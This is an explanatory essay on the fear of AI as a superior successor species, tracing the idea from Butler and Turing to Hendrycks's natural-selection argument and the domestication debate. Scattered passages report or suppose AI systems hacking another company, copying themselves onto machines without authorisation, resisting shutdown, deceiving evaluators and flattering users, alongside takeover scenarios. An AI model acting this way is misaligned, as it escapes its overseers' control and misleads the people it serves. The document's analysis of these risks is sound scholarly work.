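# AI as a successor species superior to humans: the fear and the arguments for and against it

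## The fear and its history

Artificial intelligence (AI) as a successor species is the idea that people are building machines that will surpass them at everything and replace them as the dominant beings on Earth. People who describe AI this way compare it to the arrival of a rival form of life and think the usual comparison with inventions such as electricity or the internet is too mild. Most of them fear it, though a few have welcomed it, and many researchers think the description is speculative or misleading. The idea dates from 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

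Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In an October 2025 interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he asked listeners to stop thinking of superintelligence as just another technology and "to actually think of it as a new robot species". He said that humans keep tigers in zoos because humans are smarter, and that bringing a smarter species to Earth is roughly like inviting an alien invasion. He added that he would worry even without the risk of extinction, because he does not want his two-year-old son to grow up economically obsolete. He thinks most people want AI tools they can control, for purposes such as curing cancer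 or preventing traffic accidents.

Tegmark made the case again a year later, in an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* ("Superintelligent AI may become a new species", 2026), he counted as a species anything that can preserve its own complexity and copy itself. He pictured robots that clear land, build factories and make more robots. He asked whether humans would still be in charge of the planet afterwards and, if not, why they should agree to that. He imagined a conflict that could arise without any hatred of humans, in which robots set out to cover California with data centres and treat residents trying to save their houses as an obstacle.

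Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the same word in a September 2026 post included in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He wrote that companies cannot control even today's systems, and that if they did learn to control later ones, they would have made "a new artificial species of superintelligences" that obeys a tiny handful of people.

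### Models, AGI and superintelligence

The systems that worry Tegmark and Kokotajlo would descend from today's AI models. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. A computer runs the model on an example, such as text with the next word hidden, measures the error in the model's output, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, developers reward the model for solving problems or for giving answers that people prefer. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company can run thousands of instances of one model at once.

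Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Superintelligence is a level of AI beyond AGI. The oldest definition still in use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with 71,390 signatures by one count, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans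 on essentially all cognitive tasks". The petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support.

These definitions are similar, but they leave unclear how capable a machine must be to qualify. A machine could beat the best human at each individual task and still be less capable than eight billion people working together. Tegmark told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all of humanity combined "would certainly count", which is a much stronger condition than Good's. The definitions cover only performance and don't mention bodies, reproduction or goals.

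The question seems pressing to many people because of what AI insiders have been saying. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. CBS News reported both statements, and also that a model OpenAI was testing had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, with the company's model Claude.

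Statements like these are good evidence of what people in the industry believe, but much weaker evidence of when anything will happen. The AI Futures Project's own forecast ranges from one year to ten. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans.

### From Butler to Turing

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman then living in New Zealand, was the first person to work the idea out. The Press of Christchurch printed his letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that machines had gone from the lever to the great steamships in a fraction of the time that animals and plants had needed for comparable changes. People were also giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had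 done for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that humans would in time become "the inferior race". The letter is also the first text in this line of thought to call machines a species. Butler wrote that they depend on man for "the continuance of their species".

Most of the letter is oddly cheerful. Butler predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than in his wild state. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. If humanity died out, he argued, the machines would suffer as badly as humans would if every other animal vanished. This argument holds only while machines depend on people, and Butler conceded that they might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. In the last paragraphs, he called for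 "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. He wrote that if people answered that this was impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, with its talk of courtship between steam engines, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant.

Samuel Butler kept changing his mind. In 1865 he presented machines as extensions of the human body that would improve the species (Taylor and Dorin, 2018, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*). By 1872 he was worried again. His novel *Erewhon* contains *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by a fictional scholar who fears no existing machine but fears "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are turning into something else. The scholar would therefore destroy the most advanced machines while they are still harmless, and he does not trust the moral sense of any machine. Many people today make the same argument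 about AI, that we should judge it by how fast it is changing and act before it becomes dangerous.

Butler's scholar answered the obvious objection that machines do not breed by arguing that machines already make other machines, and that reproduction can be collective, as when bees pollinate plants. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, had described to a Cambridge debating club how machines could evolve. He imagined a learning machine that builds others like itself with slight accidental variations. The versions best at getting fuel would last longest, so natural selection would operate on them.

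Novelists and scientists took up the theme in the early twentieth century and disagreed about whether it was bad. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in the care of a global Machine, grow physically feeble, and die when its repair system fails. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", factory-made workers rise against their makers, who can bargain only with the formula for making more robots. In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), machines design their own offspring and take over as the inevitable next stage of evolution. Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) comes closest to Tegmark's phrase. A character watching robots that build and redesign themselves wonders whether this is "the beginning of a new species", the "race to come after man".

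Other writers welcomed the idea of a successor, or at least took comfort in it. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal wrote in 1929 that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and expected people to replace their bodies part by part with better ones. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), the last two humans comfort themselves that the machines, "the children of men", will go on. Taylor and Dorin also count Čapek among the writers who saw machine successors as a way to extend humanity's reach beyond its own extinction. But they found that takeover was the most prominent theme overall, and that none of the writers who imagined a friendly partnership was fully convinced by it. They searched mostly in English and warn of a possible dystopian bias, since young white men wrote most of the works.

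Tegmark traces his own version to the mathematician Alan Turing. In the account he gave The World, Turing warned in 1951 that a "new species of superintelligent robots", once built, would by default end up in charge. This is close to Turing's idea but not to his wording. *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May and repeated on 3 July, did use the word "species", but for human beings. Even if people kept thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The nearest he came to calling machines a rival species was to compare the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, which he said nobody worries about because those animals change so slowly. He did not speak of robots either, and he hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines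 a human shape.

The remark about who would be in charge comes from another radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). Turing argued that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Tegmark therefore reports the prediction correctly, but the references to a species and to robots are his own.

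### From Good to Suleyman

In 1965, Good added a mechanism. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass humans at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than humans can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Butler had people improving the machines, but in Good's version they need only build the first ultraintelligent one. After that, Good wrote, people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

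Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity* and that turned out wrong. By 1998 Good had changed his mind about the machine's effect on human survival. In an autobiographical note written in the third person, which New Statesman (2023) reprinted in part, he wrote "He thinks we are lemmings" and suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

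In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to inherit the world. He was content with this because he regarded them as humanity's offspring.

The word "species" came back into regular use in the 2010s, now often among the people building AI. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, in this case dominance, "they are going to have conflict". He proposed that humans and machines merge. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page on arguments that AI poses an existential risk, dates the passage to 2015, though it appears to come from Altman's blog post "The Merge" of December 2017. In 2015 Bostrom criticized reliance on an off switch, which Turing had counted on to keep machines subservient. He argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reason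 to switch humanity off but could not, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "the gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy alongside more intelligent machines.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, turned the comparison into an argument with parts that one can check. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called it the "second species" argument, after the worry that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. He defended four claims, each as a significant chance in the absence of a concerted effort at prevention:

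- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with ours.
- They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo kept "species" in quotation marks, and nothing in the four claims depends on biology.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the word "species" more warmly. In a TED talk in April 2024, he proposed that people think of AI as something like a new digital species, but asked them not to take it too literally. He had in mind companions that talk, remember and act for their users. In November 2025, he announced that Microsoft would pursue a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within set limits and in the service of people. His move from a metaphor of independent life to a promise of control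 suggests that the word "species" had committed him to little.

### Three claims in one phrase

Calling AI a superior successor species means claiming that AI systems would be a species, would be superior to humans in every measurable way, and would take our place. Someone can accept any one of these claims and deny the other two.

An AI could be a new species, or surpass humans, without succeeding them. Pigs and rats are species, but they are neither superior to humans nor replacing them. Computer viruses already reproduce, as Taylor and Dorin point out, but even one that reproduced well enough to be called a species would still be a very limited piece of software. Good's docile machine surpasses every human at every intellectual task, but it need not copy itself or want anything, and its owners stay in charge. Kokotajlo's obedient superintelligences would be both a species and superior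 to humans, but a small group of people would still rule, which is a frightening outcome for everyone else.

Machines can succeed humans without being superior to them. In Joseph Kelleam's story *Rust* (1939), robots outlive humankind and then corrode, unable to work out how to build more of themselves. Succession also does not require a war between humans and machines. In Campbell's *The Last Evolution*, the machines are humanity's allies, and invaders from another solar system kill the humans.

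"Succeed" also has two meanings, and writers often switch between them without saying so. In disempowerment, humans survive but no longer have effective influence over what happens to them, like Butler's well-fed domestic humans. In replacement, humans cease to exist, or cease to matter to how the world runs, and AI systems take their place. Tegmark's question about who will be in charge of the planet is about disempowerment. Good's "extinction" is literal replacement, which is harder to establish because showing that machines would end up in control does not show that they would have any reason to get rid of us.

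## Whether AI systems could be a species

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species without settling on one, partly because a definition that works for birds can fail for bacteria. AI systems fit none of the main definitions well.

### Three biological definitions

The best-known definition of a species, proposed by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr in 1942, is a group of populations that interbreed, or could, and that do not interbreed with other such groups. Horses and donkeys are separate species because their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile. AI models do not mate, so on a literal reading the definition excludes them. Merging models is a partial parallel to interbreeding. Developers who have trained two copies of one model for different tasks can often average the two sets of weights and get a model with some of the skills of both. Averaging two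 models that started from different random weights usually produces a useless model, which looks a little like a fertility barrier between families of models. Failing Mayr's test is only weak evidence that AI models cannot be species, since bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, also fail it and biologists still classify them into species.

Phylogenetic definitions go by ancestry instead. In Joel Cracraft's 1983 version, a species is the smallest group of organisms that share a line of descent and that biologists can tell apart from other groups. Some AI models fit this definition. When a company publishes a model's weights, other developers train variants of it, and then variants of those variants, which produces a clear family tree. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that the more freely developers share improvements between lineages,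 the more tangled the lines of descent become. Bacteria also swap genes, sometimes across species, so tangled descent alone does not rule AI out. A more serious problem is that developers often train a new model from random weights. Such a model has no parent in the way an animal does, even if it carries on an older model's name.

Ecological definitions distinguish species by how they live. Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976 that a species is a lineage with its own niche, roughly the resources it uses and the conditions it lives in. Commercial chatbots all need chips, electricity and people willing to pay for their output, so by this test rival companies' chatbots might all be one species and a chess program another, whatever their ancestry.

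The ecological definition comes closest to the fear, because species that depend on the same scarce resources compete, and one may drive out the other. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's 2026 announcement of a paper on evolving AI, argues that because humans and AI systems share resources, an AI that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. That follows only if nobody can stop the copying. Cattle also use land and water that people need, but farmers control how many cattle there are.

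### Weights, instances and versions

Anyone can count tigers. To count AI systems, one must first decide what the individual is, and the answer changes the numbers enormously.

If the individual is a set of weights, a company's main model is one individual however many copies are running, and the world has only a few dozen leading models. If each running copy, or instance, is an individual, there are far more. But instances of one model all have the same weights, so they resemble a colony of aphids, in which a mother produces genetically identical daughters. An instance also usually leaves nothing behind, because whatever it picked up during a conversation is lost unless someone stores it.

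The individual could also be the whole line of versions a company sells under one name. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's language models as roughly a case of "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update the models, and the improvements accumulate, but the models do not reproduce on their own. That makes a line of models more like one long-lived organism that keeps learning than a species.

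Agents complicate the count further. An agent is a model together with the instructions, tools and memory that let it carry out tasks. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. The agent's code varies and passes to the next generation, while the language model underneath can stay the same.

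Whether one counts models or instances affects how one interprets the warnings. According to InternetUA, Tegmark asks how humanity could control billions of machines that are smarter and faster than people and share knowledge almost instantly. He is counting bodies or instances, all of which could be copies of three or four models.

AI systems can be copied exactly, which has no close parallel in animals. Boudry and Friederich cite a figure for cells with a nucleus of at most about one lasting mistake per ten billion letters of DNA copied. A human cell has around six billion letters to copy, so mistakes still turn up every few divisions. A computer that copies a weights file and checks the result makes none. But natural selection needs variation, which exact copying does not provide. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginal cases of evolution because the viruses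 multiply without changing. AI models do change, but mainly because developers change them.

Developers can also train one model on another's output, a technique called distillation. The second model picks up much of the first one's behaviour without receiving any of its weights, and the two can have quite different designs. Bacteria do something similar when they take up stray DNA, but only a few genes at a time. Human teaching is perhaps closer, although no teacher can pass on nearly everything to a pupil.

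AI models can also pass on what they learn. Every copy of a retrained model has the new skill, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gained from his work. A developer who kept a retired model's file can bring the model back years later, which nobody can do with an extinct animal such as the dodo.

### Tegmark's looser definition

Tegmark's test, whether a thing preserves its complexity and copies itself, avoids most of these difficulties, and he says that AI can of course copy itself. The test is close to the definition of life in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. It is a reasonable definition of life, but it doesn't define where one species ends and the next begins, which is the question Mayr, Cracraft and Van Valen were trying to answer. It also gives odd results on borderline cases.

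A virus is inert outside a cell and relies on the cell's machinery to make copies of it. It therefore qualifies as a species only if reproduction can depend on equipment outside the organism. By that standard, an AI model that runs on a company's servers can qualify too.

A definition that requires reproduction excludes mules, which keep their bodies in repair for thirty years or more but cannot reproduce. It also excludes any single human being, since nobody can have children alone. The definition therefore has to apply to populations, and applying it to an AI requires knowing which population the AI belongs to.

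A salt crystal grows by adding atoms in a fixed pattern, and a chip of it can seed another crystal in the right solution. Only the word "complexity" excludes it from Tegmark's definition of life, which sets no minimum level of complexity.

A company can replace all its staff and equipment over a century and still keep its structure, and a fast-food chain opens hundreds of nearly identical branches. If keeping a structure and making copies were enough to be a species, a fast-food chain would qualify, although biologists would not call it one.

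A computer worm is a program that copies itself across a network of machines. It does not repair itself, but it hardly needs to because it has so many copies. It passes the test more easily than the chain does, because no manager has to approve each new copy.

A definition of species that includes both fast-food chains and computer worms is little help in judging danger. The more useful distinction is that a worm copies itself, while a chain needs people to open each new restaurant. People also nearly always do the copying for today's AI systems. Engineers load a model's weights onto more servers when demand rises, and hobbyists download published weights to their own machines.

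Some AI systems have reportedly copied themselves, at least in research. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, cites two preprints. One reports AI systems replicating without explicit prompting, and the other reports systems exploiting security holes in other machines to copy themselves there without authorisation. The paper adds that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Tegmark is therefore right that some AI systems can copy themselves, but it doesn't follow that AI systems now spread that way.

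### Natural selection without biology

Evolution by natural selection does not depend on any definition of species, and it does not need DNA either. Butler and Marshall had already guessed this in the 1860s. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
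- Differential reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

Wherever all three hold, the population will change. The Price equation, which George Price published in the same year, gives the size of the change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in each parent, w is the number of copies that parent leaves, and a bar means an average over the population. The first term measures selection, or how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more copies. The second term measures how the trait changes in transmission, with Δz as the difference in the trait between a parent and its copies.

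Suppose half of all running copies are of model variant A and half are of variant B, and A is copied three times for each copy of B. Each pair of one A and one B is then replaced by three As and one B, so A's share rises from 50% to 75%. In the equation, let z be 1 for A and 0 for B. The values of w are 3 and 1, with an average of 2. The covariance of w and z is 0.5, and dividing it by 2 gives the rise of 0.25. The second term is zero because the copies are exact. Another round at the same rates would raise A's share to 90%.

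Suppose developers retrain one in every three new As to behave like B. The second term becomes −0.25 and cancels the first. A's share stays at 50%, even though A is copied three times as often as B. A trait can therefore be strongly selected for without becoming more common, if people keep correcting it.

The equation only records the effect of differences in copying, whatever causes them. Variant A might have spread by breaking into servers, or because customers liked it better. The equation alone therefore can't be used to forecast the character of future AI.

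### Hendrycks's argument

The most detailed attempt at such a forecast comes from Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks, the director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reasons roughly as follows:

1. There will be many different AI agents, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and modify old models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before.
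3. Some agents will spread more than others, so natural selection applies to AI.
4. Competition will push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to AI and to check them less. Those that hold back will lose to those that don't.
5. In these conditions, agents with fewer scruples will tend to win. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it.
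6. Agents that are hard to switch off will outlast agents that are easy to switch off, for instance because a business has come to depend on them.
7. AI generations could eventually pass in minutes, so changes that take animals thousands of years could happen very quickly.
8. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish, even if some developers build kind ones.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no motive or intention. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

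The first three steps are easy to accept, perhaps too easy. Hendrycks illustrates them with web browsers, which differ, build on earlier versions and win or lose users, as when Chrome displaced Internet Explorer. Browsers met Lewontin's conditions throughout, and selection among them gave people tabs and pop-up blockers without leading to anything dangerous.

So the argument depends mainly on steps 4 to 6. Hendrycks supports them with historical evidence that developers have repeatedly given up safety properties for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learn for themselves, and even their makers do not fully understand them. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for capability, but it isn't evidence that the systems have become more selfish in any sense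 that should worry us.

Hendrycks's argument depends on selection favouring AIs that deceive people and resist shutdown, but a product can spread widely without doing either. His broad use of "selfish" obscures this gap. He writes that when an AI automates a task and leaves someone jobless, that is often selfish behaviour, but power looms also left weavers jobless. Hendrycks acknowledges that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives this selection.

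### Dogs, cattle and AI models

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet people have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, and this selection has made dogs mostly meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. The evolution of wild animals is near the Darwinian end, with small random variations and nobody directing the process. Technology is much nearer the other end, because engineers make large changes on purpose and have some idea what the changes will do. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shows that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but then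 draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no one is choosing. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the distinction because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but they think it is crucial for predicting whether AIs will be selfish.

Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds on its own has gone feral. By this test, today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

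I take this to be a sound objection to step 3 of Hendrycks's argument doing the work of steps 5 and 6.

 

Breeders select for the traits they want, which may not include gentleness. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", giving the examples of fighting dogs and of armies that might select AI systems for lethality.

Breeders control which animals reproduce, but not everything the breed becomes. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which a breeder has a result in mind, and unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they prize, destroy the worthless ones, and slowly transform the breed without meaning to. Bulldog breeders, for example, liked flat faces and ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe.

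### Traits that nobody ordered

The best reply to the domestication objection builds on this weakness and comes from *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They think even the breeder scenario can go wrong. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have no effect on whether the farmer stays in control. They contrast this with AI developers, who select for cognitive ability, the trait whose superiority in humans lets them control animals.

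Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is true, but chess programs are a poor test because, as Boudry and Friederich note in their joint paper, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also report that many people expect developers to build systems that do. A system that understands how people select it could behave well in front of them and differently elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point against Hendrycks, but it does not rule out selfishness that arises in some other way.

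Müller and his co-authors also argue that no single breeder is in charge. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement or for getting past content filters, and attackers will select for skill at attacking. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can join in. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type when so many people are selecting for different traits. If someone breeds a harmful AI for profit, he says, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

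Boudry is right that none of this is blind selection. But selection that isn't blind can still produce traits that harm people, including traits no one intended. Few customers would ask for a sycophantic AI, for example, but their approval helped to produce one. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that rewarding models for answers that people approve of could teach the models to say what people want to hear. Boudry, arguing that AI is safely domesticated, describes today's systems as obedient and helpful "to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic".

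Flattery is very different from seizing power, and developers can train against it once they notice it, as in the second half of the Price example, where correction cancels selection. But developers can correct only the faults that testers can see. Müller and colleagues argue in their July reply to Boudry that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

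Both sides agree that if feral AI systems copied themselves with variations and without permission, selection would favour the copies best at surviving. Software experiments support this. In Tierra, a simulated world where small programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites appeared, and then parasites of the parasites, though nobody had designed them. Attempts to wipe out feral AI could make the problem worse. Müller and his co-authors compare such attempts to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

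Boudry thinks some AI will probably escape in this way eventually, by accident or because someone releases it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a real catastrophe, and he points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He concedes that human hunters are an exception, because they wiped out several species of large animals, but he replies that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones, not just with large, dumb animals. This may well be true, but then humanity's safety would depend on the loyalty and skill of other AI systems.

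Judgements differ on how close any of this is. Boudry argues that even the Darwin Gödel Machine is ordinary breeding, because people choose the programming tests that decide which agents leave descendants. Müller and his co-authors answer that self-copying has already happened in research, that AI abilities are improving fast, and that the stakes are too high for regulators to wait for certainty. They call their own view of the timing an "intuition".

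### Humans and AI as one organism

Some biologists have suggested that humans and AI could instead evolve into a single unit, with AI as neither livestock nor a rival. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a paper in which Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg compare this to the origin of complex cells, when two microbes merged and their descendants could no longer live apart. In the merged unit, people might supply energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative, but they see early signs of it in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and access to jobs and education, and in a growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions.

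For such a merger to count as a new evolutionary individual, human–AI combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation as wholes, so using an AI every day is not enough. Rainey's 2026 paper describes three possibilities. AI systems that never reproduce, such as today's language models, could still change which humans or human groups do well, but this would not create a new individual. AI lineages that do reproduce could form partnerships with humans like the one between the two microbes. Parents could also hand AI systems down to their children as a normal part of growing up, so that the child and the AI develop together.

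Rainey also discusses certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that have become infectious. Their cells descend from the body of one animal that died long ago, and they now live as parasites that spread from host to host. These cancers show that part of a lineage can break away and become an independent, hostile one. The fact that AI began as a human product therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain one.

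Hochberg says that a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of the great transitions in evolution involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of life. People who fear a successor may not find this comforting. One of those two microbes evolved into mitochondria, which supply energy inside nearly every complex cell. Mitochondria have been enormously successful by the standards of evolution, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live on their own. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes a human equivalent, in which people become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. Humans would lose power in that case, even though AI would not have replaced them.

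### Which sense of "species" the fear needs

Whether AI systems are a species in the biological sense does not settle whether people should fear them. Cattle are a species by all three biological definitions, but they do not threaten human rule. A single AI system with one set of weights and no offspring would not be a species by any of the three, but people would have good reason to fear it if it controlled the power grid and the army and no one could switch it off. Ngo's four claims also do not depend on AI systems being a species in the biological sense.

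The fear does need a rival group. The machines would have to pursue aims that conflict with ours, act together or at least not cancel out one another's efforts, and keep going when people try to stop them. Tegmark's remark that agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated and quarrelled with one another is about this sort of group, and would be just as relevant if the agents had no ancestors and never had descendants.

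The technology investor Elad Gil distinguishes AI as a tool from AI as a competing species, and his idea of a competing species is largely about independence from people. In his view, AI becomes a threat to the whole human species when it can improve and copy itself and robots are good enough to build their own factories. He thinks the second condition may be enough by itself. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who do its physical work. Butler's machines had the same reason to treat people kindly. Once machines no longer need people, Gil expects the two sides to negotiate over land and lithium mines, which an owner and a tool would never do. All of this could happen with machines that engineers designed from scratch, without natural selection.

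Unlike the looser sense of "species", the biological sense explains how machines could become selfish and hard to remove without any human or machine planning it, and without the machines being very intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals even though it has no brain. For this to happen with AI, unauthorised copies would have to survive, differ from one another, and pass on the differences that helped them survive. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to meeting such conditions, and to examine the whole system of agents around a model as well as the model's own abilities.

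## What "superior in every measurable way" means

Someone who calls AI superior in every measurable way might mean that it is better than humans on average, better on every test, or better at everything that matters. Suppose a person scores 8 out of 10 on each of three tests and an AI system scores 10, 10 and 6. The system has the higher average, about 8.7 against 8, but it is not better on every test because it scores lower on the third. Whether it is better at everything that matters depends on how much the third test matters, and to whom.

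### On average, on every test, or where it matters

To average the scores, someone has to decide how much each test counts. If the third test counts for a share w of the total and the other two split the rest equally, the system scores 10 − 4w and the person still scores 8, so the system is ahead only when w is below one half. If the third test measures how well the test-taker notices its own mistakes, it might count for little when the job is writing birthday poems and for more than half when the job is running a nuclear power station.

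OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a kind of average that weights tasks by pay, so it gives no weight to bringing up one's own children. The company now thinks it has roughly met this standard. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as likely marking the onset of AGI.

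If "superior in every measurable way" means better on every test, nobody has to decide how much each test counts, and rescaling a test's scores doesn't change who won. But the claim is false if AI loses even one test, and it can't be proven by winning because someone can always write another. The Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence is close to this reading, although its phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" allows for a few losses.

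Whether an AI is "better at everything that matters" depends on the purpose. The quality of its novels, for example, matters to a publisher but not to an army. The fear of a successor concerns the abilities that would help machines take control, and a system could have all of them while being bad at many other things.

### A typical person, the best specialist, or everybody

The claim also depends on whether AI is compared with a typical person, the best person in each field, or humanity with its institutions. Chess programs on phones beat typical people, and the strongest programs also beat the world champion. Nobody is both the world's best surgeon and its best number theorist, so an AI could be more capable overall than any living person and still be worse than the best specialist in every field.

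Humanity with its institutions is a far higher bar, and Tegmark used it when he spoke of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. It includes libraries, laboratories, computers, and colleagues who catch one another's mistakes. If it also includes AI tools, humanity can hardly fall behind AI as long as people can direct those tools, so the comparison then depends on whether people keep control of them.

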